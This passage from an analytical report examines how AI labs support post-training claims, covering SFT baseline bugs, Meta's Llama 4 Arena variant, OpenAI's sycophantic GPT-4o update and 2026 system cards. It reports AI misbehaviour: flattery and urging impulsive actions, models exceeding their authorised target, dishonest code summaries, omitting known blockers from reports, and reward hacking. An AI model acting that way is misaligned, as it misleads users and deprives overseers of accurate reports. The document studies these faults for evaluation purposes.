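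The second bug gave portions of different lengths the same weight. Suppose one portion has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average is 1.1, but the software calculated 1.5, so tokens in short answers counted for too much.

Limozin and colleagues repaired the bugs separately and together, running each version three times on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

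| SFT software | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3 |
| Second bug repaired | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed bug repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| Separate software without the bugs | 53.8 |

After reinforcement learning, the repaired pipeline averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, 3.8 points above SRFT, the best of the five mixed methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, the pipeline led the best mixed method by 22.2 points. SRFT still led on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9.

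Training settings, as well as bugs, led to weak baselines. The SRFT researchers trained their SFT model with a learning rate ten times lower than the other teams used. When Limozin and colleagues copied those settings, the SFT model averaged 48.3, compared with 53.8 under the usual settings. With the stronger baseline, SRFT's lead over plain SFT fell from 7.6 points to 2.1.

The evidence against the mixed methods is strong but uneven. Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the five, LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the Qwen scores for the other three from the original papers. Their LUFFY run scored 3.8 points below the published average, which shows how far results can differ between teams. They also could not confirm the SFT set-up behind two of the methods, because the original papers did not describe it fully. A mixed stage might still help after properly run SFT, but none of the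 papers had reported that combination.

Limozin and colleagues found the DeepSpeed bug because the training data and software were public and they could train the same model with two independent programs. No reader could have found it in a list of test settings, or even by retesting the finished models. When a lab's training software is private, only the lab can run this cross-check.

### What open releases make checkable

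Most of these checks needed only a public base model. Some developers also publish checkpoints from between the stages of post-training, which lets outsiders test what each stage did. The open checkpoints behind the calibration studies of Llama and Qwen covered only the start and end of post-training. Three well-known releases differ in how much further they go:

| Release | Public checkpoints | Post-training data | Training code |
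|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Base model, R1-Zero, R1 | Not in full | No |
| Tülu 3 (November 2024) | After SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, all built on Meta's Llama 3.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | Base model, after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR | Yes, along with the pre-training data | Yes |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its base model with reinforcement learning alone. In the peer-reviewed version of its report, which *Nature* published in September 2025, the score on AIME 2024 rises from 15.6% to 77.9%. The January preprint gave a final score of 71.0%. Either gain is far too large to be seed noise. Because both checkpoints are public, anyone with enough hardware can test how much of the gain depends on the prompt.

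DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, and the *Nature* paper gives a score after each. On AIME 2024, the model scored 59.0% after a first round of SFT, 74.0% after reinforcement learning, 78.1% after more SFT and 79.8% after a last round of reinforcement learning. The last gain amounts to about half a question, so it could easily be noise. DeepSeek credits that round mainly with better results on tests of chat quality. Outsiders can't retest the first three stages because DeepSeek did not release those checkpoints. *Nature* published the referees' reports, but referees normally judge the paper without retraining the model.

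The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit organisation in Seattle, released all the stages of Tülu 3. For the version with 8 billion parameters it reported these scores:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Average of six safety tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
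| Average of all tests | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 |

DPO accounts for most of the improvement after SFT, while RLVR adds 0.4 points to the average. Comparing only the first and last columns would hide this. In the same table, the safety average fell by 7.6 points while the overall average rose. Anyone can download the three checkpoints and test whether the drop is real.

Ai2 divided its tests for Tülu 3 into a development set, which guided its decisions, and an unseen set, which it kept for the end. This is a partial substitute for pre-specification, because developers can't tune a model to results they haven't looked at. One unseen test gave the model new kinds of precise instructions, such as rules about the form of an answer. The model scored far lower on it than on IFEval, the development test of the same skill. The new instructions may have been harder, but overfitting to IFEval would also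 produce this gap.

Olmo 3 can be checked more thoroughly because Ai2 also trained the base model and published its pre-training data. Outsiders can therefore search all the training data for test questions, which is impossible with Qwen or Llama. Ai2 also ran the placebo test, training from the base model with random rewards, and found no improvement. In December 2025 it released Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, made by continuing the previous version's reinforcement learning for about three more weeks. Ai2 reported gains of more than 5 points on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. Both versions are public, so outsiders can compare the model before and after the extra training, with pre-training unchanged.

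### Variation between training runs

A released checkpoint comes from a single training run, which is not always typical. While developing Tülu 3, Ai2 trained SFT models with several seeds and kept the best one for each model size. That is sensible when building a product, but the best run's score overstates the recipe's average performance.

The best measurements of this variation come from small models. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with 13 versions of GRPO, using the same 12 seeds for each (156 runs). Ordinary GRPO improved the average score on 12 tests by 7.76 points. Eight of the other versions selected or reweighted the model's answers to make training more efficient, and several closely followed published methods. None was clearly better than ordinary GRPO, and their averages were within about a point of each other. With only one run per method,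 a paper could easily have presented one of them as an improvement.

The choice of tests also mattered. Liang and colleagues ranked nine versions of a related model on six tests, five of them in mathematics, and again on all 12 tests. The two rankings tended to run in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.33). The six tests left out logic puzzles.

Researchers still publish results from single runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RLVR from November, criticises this habit and the reporting of the highest score reached during training. Picking the highest score biases the result upward. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will be about 3 points above the true level on average. An independent retest of the chosen checkpoint removes this bias, but the variation between training runs remains. Measuring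 that variation takes more runs, which outsiders can afford for a model with 7 billion parameters but rarely for one the size of R1.

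## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, and the choice of which results to publish

A researcher who reports the highest score from a training run overstates how good the model is, and so does a lab that trains and tests many versions of a model but publishes only the best result. In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 models with a leaderboard score from a version it never released. Other researchers then found that Meta had privately tested dozens of versions.

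### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Researchers from the group LMSYS and the University of California, Berkeley, launched the website Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. According to the site's help page, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking.

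Simply counting wins would favour models that faced weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a score for every model from all the votes together. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores *S*:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S_B - S_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means winning about 53%. Two models that have never been matched against each other can still be compared through shared opponents.

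Chatbot Arena scores models by its visitors' preferences, whereas most benchmarks use an answer key. Visitors may prefer an answer because it is correct, or because it is long, friendly and neatly formatted. Post-training affects all of these qualities, so a lab can raise its model's Arena score without making the model more knowledgeable.

### The two versions of Maverick

Meta released the models Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. In its launch post, Meta (*The Llama 4 herd*, 2025) praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is the chess rating system whose scale the Arena borrowed.) That score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

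The experimental version differed from the one people could download. In its fine print, Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality" (The Verge, *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, 2025). Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena".

The Arena's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please voters. They also released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results and promised to test the downloadable version (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). That version ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

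The rank makes the released model look worse than it was, because neighbouring models often have very similar scores. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. But a reader of the launch post would have expected it to rank near the top of the Arena.

The experimental version succeeded partly because of its style. Its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Arena also publishes a ranking with "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. In that ranking, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. Either the customisation also improved the content of the answers, or voters liked something that the adjustment didn't cover, such as a chatty tone.

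The Verge wrote that Meta had not explicitly broken the Arena's rules. That is debatable, at least if the rules from May 2024 still applied, because they limited the public leaderboard to models that third parties could use (LMSYS, 2024). The Arena's operators were responsible for applying that rule, and they listed the experimental version anyway.

The episode also undermines Meta's claim about the effect of its post-training. In the same launch post, Meta said it had post-trained Maverick with a light round of SFT on the harder half of its examples, then reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO. It credited the design of this process with producing an "industry-leading, general-purpose chat model". Meta did not explain how the training of the experimental version differed, so readers can't tell what post-training led to the score of 1417. Meta published benchmark scores for the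 finished Maverick, but none from before post-training or between its stages.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He may have meant only the Arena score, for which Meta had disclosed the use of a different model in small print, or other results as well. A separate rumour held that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied this at the time, and LeCun's remark doesn't contradict the denial.

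### The private tests before the launch

Three weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena in March alone, or 43 including the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March, and academic labs had none.

The researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site. These included the models' answers to questions about their identity, which help to trace an anonymous model to its maker. A model can be wrong about who made it, so the count is an estimate. But the Arena's operators, who know the true number, did not dispute it, though they disputed several other figures in the paper.

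Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclose that their dealings with the site prompted the study. This is a reason to read their criticism with some care, but it matters little for a count that the operators could easily have corrected.

The count doesn't show how Meta used the results. Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, and Meta may have chosen its experimental version for other reasons. They submitted models of their own to find out what a company could gain.

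| Test | Scores | Gap | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same checkpoint of Aya Vision 8B, submitted twice | 1052 and 1069 | 17 | 4 |
| Two different variants of Aya Vision 32B | 1059 and 1097 | 38 | 9 |

The first gap must be due to chance, because the two entries were the same model. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so a gap of 17 is about 1.1 standard errors. The operators pointed out that the two intervals overlap and that such variation is normal. They are right, but a company that may publish whichever score is higher still gains from that variation. The second gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so the higher-scoring variant probably had some real advantage with voters.

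### Why the best of 27 looks better than it is

Suppose a lab submits 27 equally good variants, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. Some variants will be lucky in their voters and prompts and others unlucky. The lab picks the highest score, which is very likely to belong to a lucky one. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of the 27 will on average appear 20 points above its true level:

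| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | With a standard error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

The first few extra variants add the most. Going from one variant to ten adds 15 points, while going from 27 to 50 adds only about two.

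More votes shrink the bias because they shrink the standard error. For a model that wins about half its battles, the standard error after *n* votes is roughly

$$SE \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points}$$

if one ignores ties and errors in the opponents' scores. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes. With 3,000 votes it falls to 6.3 points, and the best of 27 would appear about 13 points too high.

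Testing the selected variant again with new voters and prompts removes the bias. The lab chose the variant partly for its luck in the first round, and that luck doesn't carry over to the second. The new score will still have a margin of error, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

However, the Arena has to leave out the old votes. If it pools 1,200 votes from the private test with 2,400 new ones, a third of the bias remains, or about 7 points. On a benchmark with fixed questions, a fresh test also needs new questions, because a variant that happened to suit the old ones would do well on them again.

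Maverick must have fallen from second to 32nd mainly because Meta released a different model. Luck of this kind could plausibly have added 20 points to its score, which is too little to explain most of the fall. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, one place on the leaderboard was worth about 4 points, so 30 places would be more than 100 points. The spacing differs along the leaderboard, but the gap is still far larger than 20 points.

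### How the Arena replied

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of private testing. In their main text, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points. But the paper's summary box gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

Arena's operators ran their own simulation and found a much smaller effect. In a public reply, they put the bias at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. The formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, so their figure is reasonable.

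The two simulations give such different results because the operators simulated identical models, whose scores differ only by luck, while Singh and colleagues simulated variants that also differed in quality. A lab that picks the best of those variants gets a model that voters really do prefer. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena's side, argues that the gain from real differences in quality is not a problem, since a benchmark should help people find the best model.

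An example shows how the two parts combine. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 10. The measured scores then vary by

$$\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2} \approx 22.4 \text{ points}$$

and the best one will appear about 45 points above the average variant. About 9 of those points are luck and would disappear in a fresh test. The other 36 are a real advantage on the Arena.

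The operators are therefore right that luck alone adds little once a model has thousands of votes. But an advantage on the Arena may not carry over to other tests. Singh and colleagues examined this by training one 7-billion-parameter base model three times with SFT, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They then compared the three resulting models with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

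| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed flat or fell slightly. The comparison of post-training data was controlled, with the same base model and set-up throughout. The Arena's operators objected that Arena-Hard uses a language model as the judge instead of human voters, so the size of the gain may not carry over to the real leaderboard. Each mixture also had only one training run. But a difference of 26 points is far too large to be explained by the choice of 500 prompts, and it suggests that a lab can train specifically for the Arena's users.

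The operators also rejected the charge of favouritism. They wrote that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that they had published this policy in March 2024. The policy describes anonymous tests whose results go only to the developer, but it doesn't mention testing many variants of one model side by side. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside about 400 public ones.

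They had argued earlier, in a reply on X, that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, so the company can't just report its highest score from testing. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, answered that this misses the point, because a company can release whichever variant scored highest. He asked for a footnote to each top score giving the number of variants tested and the scores of the unreleased ones.

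The Arena has adopted part of what its critics wanted. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a score from private testing counts as preliminary until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. Developers that launch a model early on the Arena must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release, and the Arena removes the model if the two differ. These rules address lucky scores and the kind of switch Meta made. Companies can still test several variants privately, and the rules don't require them to publish how many.

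### From choosing variants to choosing tests

A lab that has settled on one model can still produce a similar effect by choosing which of its test results to publish. Suppose a new model is on average no better than the old one, and the lab compares them on 40 unrelated benchmarks, each with a standard error of 2 points. If it publishes the 12 most favourable results, they will show an average gain of about 2.3 points.

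A fresh test helps less here than it does with variants. Rerunning the 12 published benchmarks with new questions would remove the lucky gains, but readers still wouldn't learn about any real losses among the other 28.

The benchmarks in launch posts vary widely between developers. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these announcements, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark, for a total of 231 different benchmarks. Of those, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) each appeared in only one release.

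Even the most popular test, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The 15th most popular, another mathematics contest called HMMT, appeared in 16%. If developers chose their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and HMMT less than 3% of the time.

This makes it hard to compare models from different developers, or to follow one developer's models over time. If a test appears in only one release, readers can't check the result against any other announcement in the sample. Announcements often list rival or older models' scores on the same test, but readers must then trust the developer to have tested its competitors' models fairly. For 36 of the benchmarks, a developer had also helped create the test it used on its own model.

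Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or agentic ability. Two companies can therefore both report progress in "reasoning" based on tests that have little in common.

Some of this variety is unsurprising. The sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, which need different tests. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so other developers had only months to adopt them. Baack and colleagues also left out system cards, where developers may report results they omitted from the launch post. For example, none of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias or safety, but the researchers note that developers usually put those results in the cards.

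### Why a missing test proves little

Baack and colleagues call the published benchmarks a curated subset of what developers run internally. That is very likely true, but their data can't show that anyone hid a bad result. If one lab ran 12 tests and published them all, and another ran 40 and published the best 12, their announcements would look the same, because outsiders don't have the list of tests each lab ran. Labs also rarely publish dated plans like the ones COMPare's researchers used to spot switched outcomes.

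Labs also have good reasons to drop a test, some of which a reader can partly check:

| Reason | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation: most new models score near the maximum, so the test no longer separates them | A test on which the lab's last model scored 97% | Whether the last published scores really were that high |
| Errors in the questions or answers | Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | Whether an independent review found the errors, and whether the lab still uses the test for other models |
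| A better replacement | MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions and more answer options than MMLU | Whether the lab also reports the older model's score on the new test |
| Leaked questions | An old contest whose solutions are online | Whether the lab moved to a newer edition |

These reasons apply whichever model is being tested, and a lab could usually give them before it sees the new model's score. An omission is more suspicious when the previous model scored 60%, nobody has reported a fault in the test, and the lab doesn't explain why it stopped using it. Even then, the lab might have dropped the test because it was expensive to run or because customers started asking for different things.

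Developers are not very consistent about dropping faulty or outdated tests. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly conflicted with the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the announcements that cited the exam that year came after this review. MMLU, which also has well-known errors and a harder successor, was still among the ten most popular tests. A lab that keeps using these tests can hardly cite errors as its general reason for dropping others.

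## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its side effects

A lab can also leave a harm out of an announcement because the lab never tested for it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with post-training that made it much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations.

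### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. The April 25 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its running list of ChatGPT model changes, lists only improvements. According to the entry, GPT-4o had become better at deciding when to save memories (user details that carry over between conversations) and at solving problems in science and mathematics. OpenAI had also made "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made it more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The entry's wording still matches what BGR quoted at the time.

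Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update "improved both intelligence and personality". The technology site Neowin (2025) reported that OpenAI shared no new benchmark scores, on the grounds that such improvements are harder to quantify. According to The Decoder, Altman soon admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

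OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared that week and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback from users. A longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some for deeply personal advice. The software developer Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service failure.

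### OpenAI's account of the cause

OpenAI often develops many small changes to a model, tests each one separately, and then combines them into a single update. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data.

One of the changes added a reward to the reinforcement learning stage, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. The training already combined several weighted rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, so adding another left the existing ones with less influence. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but it doesn't explain what that reward measured.

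An invented example shows how small changes can combine into a large one. Suppose a model can give a candid answer or a flattering one, that both were equally likely before reinforcement learning, and that the candid answer earns 0.20 more reward. Three changes to the training each cut this lead by 0.08. If *d* is the remaining lead and β the size of the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, the best probability of a flattering answer is

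$$P(\text{flattering}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{d/\beta}}$$

With β at 0.05, this gives:

| Changes included | Lead of the candid answer | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 2% |
| One | 0.12 | 8% |
| Two | 0.04 | 31% |
| All three | −0.04 | 69% |

Tested separately, each change adds about 6 percentage points. Adding up the three effects would give an estimate of about 21% flattering answers instead of 69%. A lab therefore has to test the combined model for the fault, even if it has already tested each change separately.

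OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but much of it is conjecture:

| Part of the explanation | What OpenAI offers in support |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs up and down | Direct knowledge of its own training |
| Each change looked beneficial on its own | Internal tests, with no published results |
| User feedback can favour agreeable answers | A general observation, without figures |
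| The changes together weakened the primary reward | A belief ("we believe") |
| User feedback amplified the shift | A judgement ("likely") |
| Memory made the sycophancy worse | Some cases, but no evidence of a broad effect |

The update as a whole almost certainly caused the sycophancy, which appeared with the update and lessened when OpenAI rolled it back. It is much less clear which part of the update was responsible. To find out, OpenAI could have measured sycophancy in versions of the model that each included only one of the changes, or repeated the full training without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Neither of OpenAI's two posts reports such an experiment, or a sycophancy score for the model before and after the update. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", which was reasonable a week after the event.

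### What OpenAI knew before release

OpenAI had tested the model's mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucinations and deception, but mainly to track progress.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users. In such tests, it compares versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. But thumbs ratings had also served as a reward in training, so the test partly measured what the model had been trained to maximize. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and the result will look like an improvement in the A/B test.

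Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

None of the tests OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the release process did not yet include that work. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and happy users against some testers' vague unease. It launched the update because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

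The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Some testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out well, and OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens, so outsiders can't judge how strong a warning the testers gave.

### Why a list of improvements can mislead

The improvements listed in the April 25 release note may all have been real, since GPT-4o could have become better at science problems and more flattering at the same time. But the note mentioned no drawbacks, so a reader would have concluded that the new personality was simply better.

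OpenAI had no sycophancy score to publish, but it could have disclosed that it had not tested for sycophancy and that some testers had misgivings about the model's behaviour. CONSORT's two items on harms require this kind of disclosure for medical trials. If a lab doesn't list the side effects it tested for, readers can't tell whether an unreported side effect was absent or untested.

The April note was short, but so were some earlier ones. In August 2024 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and confirmed the change only the following week, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got a surprise update*. In the release note, OpenAI wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem. That is a fair reason not to describe every change in behaviour, but a lab can list the tests it ran without solving that problem.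 The note on a November 2024 update to GPT-4o mini lists the groups of users who received the update but not what changed.

### Release notes since the rollback

In its second post, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Outsiders can't verify most of these changes, but they can check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

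OpenAI made a good start. On June 6, 2025, it disclosed that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The next day's note on an update to ChatGPT's voice mode listed known limitations, including small drops in audio quality and rare unintended sounds resembling ads or background music.

Later notes on updates to existing models are less complete. The last two entries in this table come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a separate page that also covers new features:

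| Date | Model | Improvements in the note | Regressions in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, clearer advice | None |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Better follow-up tone, fewer teaser phrases | None |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, fewer overlong answers | None |
| August 6, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More reliable facts, more focused answers | None |
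| October 16, 2026 | GPT-6 Pro | Faster, better use of tools, several agents at once | None |

None of these notes includes a sycophancy result. OpenAI's promise to explain limitations covered only known ones, so the notes would be consistent with it if OpenAI had found no regressions, but it had found one in the August update.

### The August 2026 update

The system card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), reports a statistically significant regression from ChatGPT's previous model on a self-harm test that uses long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no increase in undesirable answers in its online experiments and would keep monitoring after launch.

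OpenAI's launch post, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), came out on the same day. It describes the improvements but does not mention the regression, which is reported in the card it refers readers to for safety results.

In both April 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI went ahead despite a warning from one kind of test, having seen reassuring results from users. The second time, the warning was a measured result, and OpenAI published it. Online experiments with users can easily miss a rise in a rare harm. A month before the August decision, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 0.03% of GPT-5.5's answers in ChatGPT broke the company's rules on mental health. An experiment would need about 260,000 graded answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase from that rate. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its experiment.

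Reusing a model's name also makes comparisons harder. After the August update, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to the new model in ordinary chats and to the July version in OpenAI's tools for longer tasks and coding. The card compares the new version with the "GPT-5.5 Instant June Update". The Model Release Notes list an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28 but none in June, so readers of that page can't tell whether the May update is the one used in the comparison.

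A model's behaviour can also change under the same name without any new training. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two of its settings. It accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting as well, so users who had chosen longer thinking got less of it than before until February 4, when OpenAI corrected the error and explained the update in its release notes.

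### Sycophancy scores in later system cards

Three months after the rollback, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores for GPT-4o and its successors. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o. This is similar to the 64% drop in the fast model's score on the fixed conversations.

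The agreement between the two tests is encouraging, but the card's section on sycophancy omits the number of conversations, the margin of error and the definition of the scale. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the same scoring method produced the published results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well by that method. New conversations with real users reduce this concern but don't remove it, because a fault in the scoring method would affect their scores too.

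The comparison was with the latest version of GPT-4o, not the one OpenAI had withdrawn. Neither the card nor the two posts give a score for the withdrawn version, so readers can't tell how much more sycophantic the April update made the model.

OpenAI discloses regressions more openly in its system cards than in its release notes. The GPT-5 card reports two significant regressions in the fast model, on threatening hate speech and on sexual exploitation. The GPT-5.5 Instant card reports that the model's results were similar to its predecessor's except on gore and disallowed sexual content.

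The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, however, has no separate section on sycophancy, although OpenAI tested the related problem of emotional reliance. The safety results for the August update don't include a sycophancy score either. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, as it promised in 2025. In the August launch post, it told users that GPT-5.6 Sol "offers a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn’t be useful", but gave no figure to support this.

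## Improvement claims in the system cards of 2026

System cards contain many more test results than ChatGPT's release notes, and labs rely on these results to support claims that a new model is more capable or better behaved. Labs usually compare the new model with an earlier product, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

### Six claims by OpenAI and Anthropic

The table below lists three claims about ability and three about behaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic published between June and November 2026. OpenAI made the claim about staying within scope in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, and the claim about misaligned behaviour in that model's system card. The claim about professional work comes from the November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Digital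 Applied (2026) took the two figures for Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic's system card, and Mowshowitz quotes the biology result from the card for version 5.2.

The last column gives the highest level of checking available to outsiders, from 1 (reading the report) to 4 (rerunning the test on checkpoints from before and after the training).

| Claim | Earlier model | Newer model | Test | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
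| Better professional work | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra: 5.2 points higher | Agents' Last Exam, which has a leaderboard | 3 |
| Better coding | Claude Opus 4.8: 13.4% | Claude Fable 5: 29.3% | FrontierCode Diamond | 3, with access to the tasks |
| More help with biology | Claude Opus 5.5: 8.4 working days | Claude Mythos 5.2: 15 working days | Graders' estimates of how long the work would take without the model | 1 |
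| Staying within the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol: went beyond it 48% of the time | GPT-6 Astra: 0% | OpenAI's own, without production safeguards for Sol | 1 |
| Less misaligned behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra: about half as many serious flags | Simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | 1 |
| More honest summaries of code | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% dishonest | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% | Described in Anthropic's card | 1, without the prompts |

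All six claims compare one released model with another, and none compares a model with its own base version or an intermediate checkpoint. But Anthropic evidently examines its models before they are finished, because the card for version 5.2 has a section on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) during training. None of the claims concerns calibration, and the overviews that open OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have no equivalent of the two calibration plots for GPT-4.

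The two OpenAI behaviour claims concern GPT-6 Astra because its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, brought no general improvement in behaviour. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the newer model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this fault, called "blocker deception". OpenAI also reported lower resistance to jailbreaks, which it partly restored before release. It included these unflattering results in the card's opening overview.

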